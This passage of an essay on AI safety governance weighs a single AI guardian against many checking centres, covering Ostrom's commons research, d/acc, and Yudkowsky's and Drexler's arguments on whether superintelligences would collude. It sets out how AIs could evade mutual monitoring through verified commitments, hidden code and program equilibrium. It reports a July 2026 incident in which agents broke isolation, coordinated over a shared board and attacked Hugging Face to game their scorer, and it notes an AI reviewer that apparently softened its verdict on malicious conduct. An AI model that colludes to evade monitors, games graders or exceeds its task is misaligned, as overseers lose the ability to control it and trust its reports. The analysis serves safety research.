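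If developers tested each other's models, they would be doing the job of Karnofsky's auditors. They might find a dangerous fault before a model was released, but they would not necessarily have an AI strong enough to deal with the model if it escaped. Bengio's network would also need testers and builders to share research, which competing companies have good reason to avoid.

The private companies' lead over public laboratories is a further obstacle. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said in September 2026 that AI agents from leading companies had escaped their containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks. He added that the companies describe themselves as locked in a race to make their AIs more powerful. As long as they stay ahead, a rogue AI from one of them would be stronger than any AI in a new defensive network.

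## The case for protection with many centres and none at the top

Bengio leaves open how much power an umbrella organisation should have over his network of laboratories. Advocates of polycentric protection would put no body at the top, whether a single guardian or a council of several. The objection that nothing outside a single guardian could correct its failures applies to any body with final authority. A council of five guardians would be less likely to make some mistakes, but the mistakes it did make would still apply everywhere.

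In *d/acc*, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that "the center is often itself the source of risk". He gives the example of Covid-19, where research funded by several major governments may have started the pandemic, the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air, and compulsory distancing and vaccination provoked a lasting backlash. Scientists still dispute where the virus came from, but his complaint about the WHO holds regardless, because an authority that everyone relies on can mislead everyone at once.

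The political scientist Vincent Ostrom (1972) argued in *Polycentricity* that central command works without limit only if the commander sees everything and the subordinates obey perfectly. Real commanders have too much to take in, and their subordinates slant reports to please them. A superintelligent guardian could take in far more than any ministry, so the argument about overload may weaken as AI improves.

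His other argument applies however clever the commander is. If one body makes, enforces and changes the law, nobody can hold that body to the law. Suppose a charter allows a council of guardians to close only laboratories that make pandemic pathogens. The council then closes a chemistry laboratory, and later a newspaper that published the laboratory's methods. The charter protects neither of them if the council alone can rule on what it means.

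### What the theory proposes

The theory of polycentric governance began with American cities. A typical metropolitan area had many overlapping local governments, and reformers who thought this chaotic wanted to merge them into larger units. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) noted that the reformers' ideal, a single dominant centre, was sometimes called "Gargantua". They argued that the apparent chaos might be an orderly system, and that nobody should assume it was less efficient before studying it.

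Vincent Ostrom later defined a polycentric political system as one in which many officials and bodies have limited, fairly independent powers to make, enforce and change legal rules, and none has a final monopoly on the legitimate use of force. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, he added that they must all act within a general system of rules, a requirement he admitted the 1961 article had seriously neglected. To work efficiently, the units must match the scale of the problems they deal with, cooperate where they would all gain, and have somewhere to settle their conflicts.

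The rules still have to be enforced, and Ostrom's model for this is the US Constitution, under which each branch of government can block the others, state and federal powers overlap, and individuals can take officials to court. He adds that citizens must be willing to disobey laws they believe unconstitutional and accept punishment if the courts disagree. Similarly, if one guardian closed a laboratory without good reason, another might refuse to share evidence with it, a third might reopen the supply of equipment, and a court might hear the laboratory's complaint. This assumes that no guardian can ignore the others.

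### Police departments, fisheries and forests

Elinor Ostrom, Vincent's wife and a winner of the Nobel prize in economics, tested the theory in the field. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments that served similar neighbourhoods in Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis, and other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. They found no case in which a large centralised department did better than smaller ones across several measures. In 80 metropolitan areas, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. The best number of centres depended on the job, as areas with many departments on patrol were more efficient, but so were areas where only a few organisations ran the radio systems and crime laboratories.

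Ostrom's best-known work concerns resources that many people share and any of them can overuse, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water. She found many communities that managed these without a government or a private owner, which many scholars had assumed was impossible. She found no particular rule that worked everywhere, so in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she instead proposed eight broad "design principles" that long-lived arrangements had in common.

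In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 91 studies relevant to the principles. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the studies averaged 3.73. The nine purely theoretical ones averaged only 2.33, so much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork. They also coded 77 individual cases, splitting three of the principles in two. A case supports a principle if the community met the condition and succeeded, or did not meet it and failed. The totals differ between principles because many cases lacked information on some conditions.

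| Condition | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| 1b. The resource has clear boundaries | 29 | 13 |
| 2a. Rules for use suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| 2b. Users' benefits are in proportion to their contributions | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most people under the rules can help change them | 36 | 13 |
| 4a. Monitors watch the users and the resource | 50 | 13 |
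| 4b. Monitors are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
| 5. Penalties grow with the seriousness of the offence | 25 | 11 |
| 6. Disputes have a quick, cheap local forum | 32 | 10 |
| 7. Outside governments let users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Larger organisations contain smaller ones in layers | 34 | 17 |

Accountable monitoring has the strongest support. Monitors were users or answered to users in 27 of 29 successful communities, compared with one of nine failures. By analogy, a guardian should answer to the people it watches. Layered organisation has the weakest support, since 27 of 31 successes had it but so did 13 of 20 failures. This is a problem for polycentric protection, because local centres would have to rely on layers to deal with a worldwide danger.

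These are correlations, and the causation can be reversed. Cox and colleagues describe research on 95 community forests in India, where the forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards only after a forest had deteriorated. Some critics warn that a community can formally adopt every principle while a few powerful people make the decisions.

Applying the results to existential dangers is harder still. A light first penalty makes sense in a fishery because the fishery can usually survive some cheating while the fishers find out who is responsible, but a warning to a bioterrorist after the first pandemic would come too late. Most of these communities also had a state above them. Irrigation communities in New Mexico took their disputes with one another to outside courts, and some still share water under agreements those courts reached more than a century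 ago. The police departments worked under state and federal law. So the evidence favours having many centres, but it hardly tests what happens with nothing above them. Vincent Ostrom would reply that power at the top can itself be divided, as it is in the United States, but the world's states do not share a constitution as Americans do.

### Rules in place of a ruler

Sam Altman expressed a version of this hope when OpenAI was founded in 2015. He compared AIs to people, most of whom are good and can together contain the occasional villain. He expected many AIs to restrain the few bad ones, and thought this much more likely than a single AI becoming far more powerful than everything else. The comparison works only if most AIs are good and the good ones are willing and able to act.

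*Gaming the Future*, a book by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, relies less on good intentions. In its chapter on AI, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, they quote Altman's remark but argue for a framework of rules instead of a ruler. They describe civilisation as already a kind of superintelligence, because institutions and markets combine the knowledge of many specialists who don't all have to agree on a goal. They think new AIs should join civilisation as further participants.

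Their technical model is seL4, the small core of an operating system. It contains none of the specialised knowledge in the programs that run on it, and only enforces a few rules about which requests each may make of the others. Similarly, an AI that wanted more resources would have to trade for them. People would not need to give every AI the right values, so long as none could take what it wanted by force. Their case also draws on the US Constitution, which they admire for slowing government down. They count this friction as an advantage, but it could be fatal if a guardian had only days to stop a release.

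Their second reason to avoid a single guardian is that a government might attack first if it expected a rival to gain one. Even a false belief that somebody was close to building one could therefore start a war. A world where no AI could take over would remove that motive for attacking.

The Foresight Institute framework, like Hendrycks's coalition of AIs, fails if one participant grows too strong for the rest, as its proponents acknowledge. They propose computer security that does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is, and physical defences in which the watchers watch one another. But watching may be difficult. In one experiment they describe, researchers gave an AI confidential bad news about Microsoft and told it not to reveal the news, though it could talk about the weather. When asked whether to invest, the AI mentioned clouds on the horizon. People found the answer puzzling,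 but another AI understood the warning.

The authors suggest that even AIs that outdid humans at everything might gain by trading with them, because each side can specialise in what it does relatively well. The economics is sound, but an AI could gain more by taking people's land and energy than by trading with them, so the argument works only if the ban on force already holds.

Buterin's answer is to make force less useful. In his programme of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which he first set out in 2023, he wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that do not give more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims depend on each other because free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, he expects a period of general war and then rule by the strongest. His case against a top-level guardian therefore depends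 partly on what defenders can build.

### Best effort, total effort and weakest link

How well many centres can protect people depends on how their efforts combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three patterns in a 1983 paper, and Scott Barrett applied them to worldwide problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). If x₁, x₂, … xₙ are the efforts of n centres, the protection that everybody gets may depend on

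- the best single effort, max(x₁, …, xₙ)
- the total, x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- the weakest effort, min(x₁, …, xₙ)

Deflecting an asteroid is a best-effort task, meaning that one successful attempt is enough. If five space agencies each have an 80 per cent chance of success, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.97 per cent, so duplication is very valuable. However, if a mission costs more than any one agency can afford, five underfunded attempts may all fail, and the agencies would do better to pool their money. Each agency may also wait for another to pay.

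Looking for new diseases in sewage and searching widely used software for flaws are closer to total-effort tasks. Every competent team adds something and no single lazy one ruins the result, so many centres suit this work. The usual difficulty is that each centre can benefit from the others' efforts without contributing, a problem that the successful communities Elinor Ostrom studied had learned to manage.

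Keeping a pathogen from being made anywhere is a weakest-link task. Hirshleifer illustrated this kind of task with an island where each landowner builds a stretch of sea wall and the flood comes in over the lowest stretch. If five regions each have an 80 per cent chance of stopping every attempt on their own territory, the chance that all five succeed is only 33 per cent. Adding a sixth centre helps against the asteroid, but it does nothing to strengthen the weakest centre. This is the strongest reason to want an authority that can compel a reluctant state, which is the conclusion of the vulnerable world argument.

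Some weakest-link tasks succeed without a central authority. The campaign to eradicate smallpox had to reach every country, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The World Health Organization coordinated the work but could not command governments. Most governments wanted the disease gone, and poorer countries accepted help. An unwilling participant is much harder to deal with. The Soviet Union gave the campaign large amounts of vaccine, but it also developed smallpox as a weapon, according to Ken Alibek, a former senior official in its bioweapons programme.

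Whether safety depends on the weakest effort or the best one can also change as a danger develops. Preventing anyone from making a pathogen depends on the least careful country, but once it is spreading, one team's vaccine could protect everybody. Similarly, an attacker can get in through a single neglected computer, but one good engineer's fix can be sent to every machine. Advocates of many centres therefore want to shift effort from perfect prevention to limiting the damage.

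### Making a weak link matter less

Buterin illustrates this with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. Scientists sequence the virus, and people download an update that lets their pocket air testers detect it. Instructions for making a vaccine at any modern medical facility are expected within weeks. Most people do nothing, because filters and ventilation already clean the air indoors. About 60 per cent wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The outbreak is over within two months.

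The effects of layers like these multiply. Suppose each person with a disease would normally infect three others. If clean air halves that number, and testing and masks cut the remainder by 40 per cent, each person infects 0.9 others and the outbreak shrinks. With a disease as contagious as measles, where each person can infect about 15 others who lack immunity, the same measures reduce the number only to 4.5, and the disease keeps spreading. A vaccine that protected 80 per cent of people would bring this down to 0.9, provided it arrived in time.

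A country can adopt most of these measures without anyone's permission, which makes it less vulnerable when its neighbours neglect them. If the measures cut the deaths from each release by 99 per cent, a world with ten times as many releases would still lose only a tenth as many people. This answers the weakest-link objection well for dangers that defences can weaken, but poorly for a weapon that defeats all the layers together. Mirror bacteria might do so if they spread through soil and water as well as air, and vaccines might not help because they depend on an immune system that may barely recognise the bacteria.

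A hostile AI might use a plague, hacking or persuasion to take over, so Buterin would combine biological defences with secure computers and tools that help people resist manipulation. He also suggests making equipment owners legally liable if an AI hijacks their equipment to cause a catastrophe. Thousands of organisations would then have a reason to secure their own systems without a central body directing them.

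The objection he found most compelling is that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there may not be enough time to install the defences, and somebody will have to slow the dangerous work as well. If liability proved too weak to slow it, he would support a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a fresh authorisation each week. Nobody could authorise one machine without authorising the rest, so an army could not quietly exempt its own.

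This would restore a little central authority to a design meant to avoid it. The three bodies could not direct anyone's research, but any one of them could halt most of the world's advanced AI by refusing to sign. A protective AI that ran on those chips would stop too. Buterin regards the measure as temporary, because work that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

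*My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, July 2025) addressed a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and leads to either utopia or annihilation by 2030. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario, including defensive technologies that people could start on immediately. Another comment in the same discussion, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, argued that weaker AIs with bad goals might be tolerable, but that the most powerful ones must be trustworthy. Layered defences do not solve this problem, because by then AIs would probably be designing the vaccines and writing the secure software. If the strongest AIs shared a hostile aim, they could supply defences that failed when people needed them.

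## The view that several superintelligences would act as one

AIs with quite different aims could still all fail to protect people if they agreed to divide whatever they took. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises this objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. If he is right, several AIs built to check each other would act as one, and people would have no say in what they did.

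### A deal that leaves people out

Yudkowsky imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals sharing the world with humanity. He expects them to cooperate with each other but not with people. They would not have to like each other, because each could reason about the others' code well enough to know which promises they would keep. People cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they could not join such a deal.

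In his main example, one AI designs microscopic machinery and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The people in charge hope that the checker will report any trap it finds. But the designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its design through, even without knowing what the checker wants. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a better offer than people can make.

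Yudkowsky adds a cruder version for readers who doubt that AIs could bind themselves like this. The designer hides code in its design for a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the designer and the checker. Only the checker, not the human overseers, is clever enough to read the hidden code. Similarly, one guardian might propose a worldwide vaccination programme that conceals a means of seizing power, and the four guardians reviewing it would find that the plan gives each of them a share.

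AIs with different goals can still be tempted to conspire. Suppose people will shut down two AIs unless the AIs conspire, in which case the AIs will toss a coin for control of the world. An AI that values control at 1, and both shutdown and its partner's victory at 0, expects 0.5 from conspiring and 0 from refusing. The gain disappears only if their goals are exact opposites, so that each values the other's victory at −1 and conspiring is worth (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Developers cannot yet set an AI's goals precisely enough to arrange that.

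A conspiracy among superintelligences might not last, because one partner could later grow strong enough to take everything. The betrayal would do little to help people who had already lost control, but an AI that foresaw it would have a reason not to join. Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on the AIs being able to make promises that remain binding after the balance of power changes.

The AIs' ability to recognise trustworthy partners could also help humanity. If six of the twenty AIs cared somewhat about human survival, they could find each other and bargain for it as a group. People might then survive but no longer be in charge. Some critics also hope that AIs which develop slowly, under human laws, will keep obeying those laws once they are powerful. Defenders of Yudkowsky's view reply that AIs stronger than humanity could negotiate new laws among themselves.

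### How programs can trust each other

The prisoner's dilemma, a standard example in game theory, shows what a binding promise would have to achieve. Suppose two AIs, A and B, check each other and both have something to hide. Each must decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to stay silent or report the other to people. The table uses the game's traditional payoffs, with A's first.

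| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A reports | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stays silent, A gets 5 by reporting and 3 by staying silent. If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and 0 by staying silent. Reporting is therefore better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both report and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had stayed silent. Advocates of mutual checking want this outcome. As Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, what game theorists call cooperation is collusion from the overseers' point of view.

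The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that the outcome can change if each player submits a program that reads the other player's program before acting. One such program, CliqueBot, stays silent if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise reports. Two CliqueBots stay silent and get 3 each. If one player switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot reports, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player has a reason to switch, so the pair forms what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Two programs that always report are also in equilibrium, so the theory shows how silence could last but not that AIs would arrive at it.

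CliqueBot is fragile because a single extra space in one copy would make both copies report. AIs from separate laboratories would never match line by line. In 2014 Mihály Bárász and colleagues described programs that look for a mathematical proof of how the other program will behave, so the exact wording of the other program's code does not matter. Andrew Critch and colleagues later studied a version called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which searches only for proofs up to a fixed length. In the reporting game, it stays silent if it can prove that the other program will stay silent towards it. Otherwise it reports, so no other program can exploit it.

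Two DupocBots seem to be stuck, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. A result in logic called Löb's theorem gets them out. Let S be the statement "both programs stay silent". The reasoning, leaving aside the limit on length, goes like this:

1. If there is a proof of S, each program will find it and stay silent, so S will be true.
2. Anyone who reads the two programs can prove step 1. In other words, the proof system can establish that if S is provable, then S is true.
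3. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. A proof of S therefore exists. Both programs find it, and both stay silent.

Critch and colleagues showed that the result still holds under the limit on length if the limit is large enough. Duclaux and colleagues have since rebuilt the theory in Lean, a system that checks proofs mechanically. The two programs need no shared history, no second meeting and no threat of later punishment.

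A larger reward for exposing a partner would not break up such a pair. If the 5 in the table became 5 million, an AI that switched to a program that reports would still get only 1, because its partner would read the new program and report too. Overseers would do better to raise the 1, which is what each AI gets when both report. If it were more than 3, the AIs would gain more by both reporting than by both staying silent. But in Yudkowsky's example the AIs expect to get half the universe each, which is more than any overseer can offer.

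### How much the AIs must know

These results require each AI to understand the other's code and to have good reason to believe that this code determines what the other does. Current AI systems meet neither requirement well. A language model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can use them to prove how it will act in a new situation. Even if somebody could, an AI might show its partner one program and run another, or its owner might retrain it the next day. Yudkowsky is writing about far more capable systems, and he suggests that they could reason about what each other's code probably contains, even if they could not read it perfectly.

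Duclaux and colleagues study this middle ground. In their model, a program receives a set of probabilities for what the other program might be. These can identify the other program exactly, which gives Tennenholtz's game, or reveal nothing about it, which gives the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. In experiments between these extremes, greater transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged as successful programs replaced unsuccessful ones in a population.

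Rewards and secrecy work best together. Suppose an AI always recognises a loyal partner and spots a disloyal one with probability q. If it spots one, both report and the disloyal partner gets 1. Otherwise, the disloyal partner gets the full reward of 5. Disloyalty therefore yields q × 1 + (1 − q) × 5 on average, which is less than the 3 from mutual silence if q is above 50 per cent. If the reward for a lone report rises to 21, q must be above 90 per cent for silence to hold, and at 201 it must be above 99 per cent. A reward for exposing others can therefore be powerful, but only if the AIs can't read each other perfectly.

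This is a good argument for guardians with different owners. Companies and governments keep their models secret, so an AI from one laboratory might be able to learn about another only by questioning it. However, the shared research and close inspections that Bengio's network relies on would also help two bad guardians verify each other's promises. Having a predictor without goals of its own, like Bengio's Scientist AI, do the inspections might reduce this problem, because the guardians would not have to see inside one another.

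Secrecy gives less protection against Yudkowsky's cruder deal. Two AIs that could not read each other might both be able to read a third system that one of them had designed, and could trust it to divide the gains. They would still have to build that system, and overseers might notice the computing power or equipment this took.

### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler answers this view by rejecting the idea that superintelligence would be a group of independent agents. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he proposes dividing large tasks among many specialised systems, much as organisations divide them among people. Some AIs compete to propose plans, others compete to find problems in them, and people choose which plan to use. Specialised agents then carry out that plan in small steps while other systems monitor the work and report to people. Drexler says he discussed the idea around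 1990 with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who urged him to publish it.

He lists six conditions that make collusion harder:

- There are many AIs, so a conspiracy has to include more of them.
- The conspiracy fails if even one refuses to join.
- The AIs differ in their histories and have opposed objectives.
- They can pass information only through a few limited channels.
- Each makes a single decision with little view of what the others do.
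- They lack shared knowledge of the situation they are in.

Drexler thinks that designers would want most of these conditions anyway. Several competing proposals usually produce a better answer than one, and critics find mistakes as well as lies. Using a fixed model for each new question gives stable results, and because the model keeps no memory between questions, it cannot reward another system for earlier cooperation. But two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate without memory or repeated interaction, so the limits on communication and shared knowledge matter most for preventing the kind of deal Yudkowsky describes.

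The number of checkers can also matter a great deal. Suppose each checker has an 80 per cent chance of joining a conspiracy, the checkers decide independently, and one honest report is enough to stop it. Two checkers would both join 64 per cent of the time, but twenty would all join only about 1 per cent of the time. This suggests that a pair is too few and that a large ensemble might be enough. But if the twenty are copies that reason alike, the chance that they all join may stay close to 80 per cent. People must also be able to tell an honest report from a false one, or a single bad checker could block everything.

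Yudkowsky would expect this independence to disappear as the AIs became more capable. He thinks any group of sufficiently intelligent agents "can probably behave as a single agent", even if people believe they are playing the agents against each other. Drexler thinks the claim that advanced AIs will inevitably collude is ill-founded. He needs to show only that some workable arrangements prevent collusion, whereas Yudkowsky's conclusion applies to all systems above some level of ability. Both could be right if AIs below that level were still capable enough to provide the protection.

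Drexler's conditions suit systems that answer questions much better than they suit guardians. Five guardians are a small group that would have to know about each other, remember past events, act repeatedly over many years and sometimes decide within days whether to close a laboratory. His argument therefore supports a guardian made of many narrow parts, with people making the main decisions, more than it supports five independent machines. However, a less careful developer could build a more unified and capable AI first. AIs assigned to catch deception may also become expert in it, which would make them more dangerous if they stopped doing that job honestly.

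### Experiments with code and prices

Language models already have some of the skills that program equilibrium requires. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs written to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked the models to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

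Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Before each new game, an agent could read the program its opponent had used in the previous game. The researchers told some agents to cooperate, some to deceive and some just to maximise their own score. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, which suggests that agents gain less from deception when their code is readable. But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which AIs that learned by trial and error, and could see each other's workings, failed to reach a cooperative equilibrium.

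The experiment also gave the agents a way to make credible commitments, which real AIs lack. The agents wrote short programs, and the researchers ran them exactly as written, so any promise in the code was binding. Nobody had to inspect the language model that wrote it. Guardians would need a similarly neutral means of enforcing commitments before they could rely on each other like this.

AIs can also collude without reading each other's code. In a 2020 study by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. They sent no messages but learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish a rival that undercut them. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer later found that language models also arrived at high prices, and that harmless-looking changes to their instructions affected how high. Cutting off communication may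 therefore not prevent collusion if AIs can observe and respond to each other's actions over many rounds. For example, if one guardian repeatedly overlooked a rival's small violations, the rival might do the same in return.

### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unauthorised cooperation among AIs happened in July 2026. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and a researcher from Redwood Research examined about 1,300 records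 of the agents' actions and reasoning.

Many of the agents had a task that was impossible to complete as instructed, because the test contained faulty problems, and they wanted the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to learn how the scorer worked. They were not trying to escape human control or gain power for its own sake. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, while only 21 mentioned helping other agents or the group. METR did not check these classifications carefully. The agents were wrong about the scorer, which did not carry out the inspection they were trying to fool.

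Even so, some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances in order to gather information for the group. One still had a very large budget but agreed, after pressure from other agents, that its own prospects were probably poor enough to make the sacrifice rational. Another abandoned a risky experiment because the danger to its own task outweighed the likely benefit. METR saw no agents trying to free-ride on the group's work, and very few explicit trades.

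This does not fit the theory of program equilibrium very well. The agents had not proved anything about each other's code, and those that ended their own runs could not expect anything in return. Their training is a more likely explanation. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, although METR did not investigate whether this caused the behaviour. The agents also understood very short messages that seemed to need more context, perhaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

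Their organisation was impressive but uneven. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) calls it a "sprawling hierarchy". Based on METR's figures, it seems to have been looser than that, since the leading coordinator sent only about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and agents sometimes ignored one another's requests to wait. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, several began signing their messages cryptographically, which can prove who sent a promise but not that the sender will keep it.

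Drexler's conditions help to show what the incident tested.

| Condition | Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of AIs | Few | Many | About 1,200 communicated |
| Effect of a refusal | The others can continue | The plan fails | The others continued |
| Similarity | Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | About 95% were one model, and many wanted to fool the same scorer |
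| Communication | Free | Limited | OpenAI intended none, but the agents found a channel |
| Decisions | Repeated and visible | Single and hard to observe | Agents worked together for days |
| Shared knowledge | Extensive | Little | Agents explained the situation to newcomers |

Five of the six conditions favoured collusion, and the large number of agents did not prevent it. Having many agents helps only if at least one is likely to refuse and its refusal can stop the plan. Of 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. METR found one that recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out, but the attack could go ahead without its help.

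The incident is strong evidence against relying on copies to check each other. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one internal OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also built. The agents began without a shared plan but still cooperated, and many knew that the attack was outside their task. Overseers would have little reason to expect better from checkers that were copies of the guardian. The incident also suggests that keeping agents isolated may be hard, since these agents turned an ordinary piece of shared infrastructure into a meeting place.

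It is much weaker evidence about guardians from different laboratories. The presence of GPT-5.6 Sol shows that cooperation did not require identical models, but two models from one company may share much of their training. None of the agents had the job of exposing the others, or a reward for doing so, and their interests hardly conflicted. A fairer test of mutual checking would use models from several companies, give some of them strong reasons to report the rest, and let them communicate. The July agents were also far less capable than the superintelligences in Yudkowsky's argument, so their behaviour cannot settle whether such systems could make binding deals.

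METR's own investigation ran into a milder version of the problem. The material was far too much for a few people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reviewer about the case, its response was that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying. METR found no specific evidence of lying, but could not rule it out.

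## Whether independently built systems fail independently

The four views differ on four questions of fact: whether guardians built by separate teams would fail independently, whether a vote among them would produce good decisions, whether they would fight one another, and whether several powers can keep sharing control. Independence comes first because most of the arithmetic in favour of several guardians depends on it. Engineers have tested this assumption on ordinary computer programs, and the results went against it.

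### Programs that vote

Running one program on three computers protects against a broken computer, but all three will repeat any mistake in the program. In the 1970s the computer scientists Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed a remedy called N-version programming. N teams each write a program from the same specification without communicating. The system runs all N versions on the same input and accepts the majority's answer. One team's mistake does no harm as long as most of the versions get that input right.

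If three versions each fail on a given input with a small probability p, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least two fail together is 3p² − 2p³, or roughly 3p². *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) illustrates how much this could improve reliability. A program that runs once a second and fails once in a million runs will fail about every 12 days. Three such programs with a voter would fail about once in 10,000 years if their failures were independent.

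US aviation regulators require critical systems to be so reliable that nobody expects a catastrophic failure in the lifetime of a whole fleet. Engineers usually take this to mean less than one failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is over 100,000 years, so nobody can confirm such a figure by testing the finished system. Multiplying the failure rates of several mediocre programs seemed to offer a way around this problem, provided the programs failed independently.

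### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether independently written programs fail independently, using 27 versions of a program for a simple missile defence system. The program had to decide from radar reflections whether an object was a threat and, if so, signal the launch of an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. All the students worked from the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed its ambiguities. They were told not to discuss the project with each other.

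Each version had to pass 200 randomly generated tests before it entered the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more tests, which they thought equalled about twenty years of use. They compared each version's 241 outputs with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 7 tests in 10,000. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 tests with multiple failures. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

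One version from Virginia failed 323 times, and one version from California also failed every one of those times. The Californian version failed only 936 times in the whole experiment, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed together.

Programmers who had no contact with each other had made similar mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can go wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer allowed for an angle of zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. The researchers suspected that some parts of a problem are harder than others for everyone, and did not think the specification was to blame.

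Avizienis and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph objected strongly, arguing that this was classroom work with no proper development rules and too little testing, on a problem too small to allow much diversity. They also cited an experiment at UCLA in which six teams wrote flight control programs in six different languages and hardly ever made identical mistakes.

Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). They wrote that their programmers had tested their own work before the 200 entry tests, and that the programs failed less often than those for which the UCLA researchers had published failure rates. The UCLA flight control experiment, which also used students, had counted identical faults without testing whether the programs failed on the same inputs, though different faults can cause failures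 on the same input. The teams' 64-page specification included the algorithms to use, which left them less room to differ. In Knight and Leveson's own experiment, a Californian programmer with over ten years of professional experience had made errors that coincided with those of a Virginia student who had none. A NASA group that included Kelly had since used 20 different programs and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

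That last result makes it hard to dismiss the finding as an accident of one classroom. Error masking, described by Bishop (1995) in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, is a better reason to doubt that the effect would be as large elsewhere. Suppose a program must raise an alarm if any one of fifteen conditions is true. A version that wrongly judges one condition to be false will still raise the alarm whenever another condition is true. Its error shows only when all the other conditions are false, and those same inputs expose errors in every other version. The missile program contained many rules of this kind, so Bishop thinks it may have been close to a worst case. The same effect could occur among guardians. A laboratory that did five suspicious things would alarm all of them despite their individual weaknesses, while one that did a single suspicious thing might go unnoticed by several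 at once.

### Cases that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically how programs from separate teams could fail together. Imagine all the programs that teams might write from a given specification, and let θ(x) be the proportion of them that would fail on input x. This measures how difficult x is. If two teams work without any contact, then on a particular input x each program has a chance θ(x) of failing, and the two failures are independent. But nobody knows in advance which input will arrive, so the overall chance that both programs fail is an average over all the inputs:

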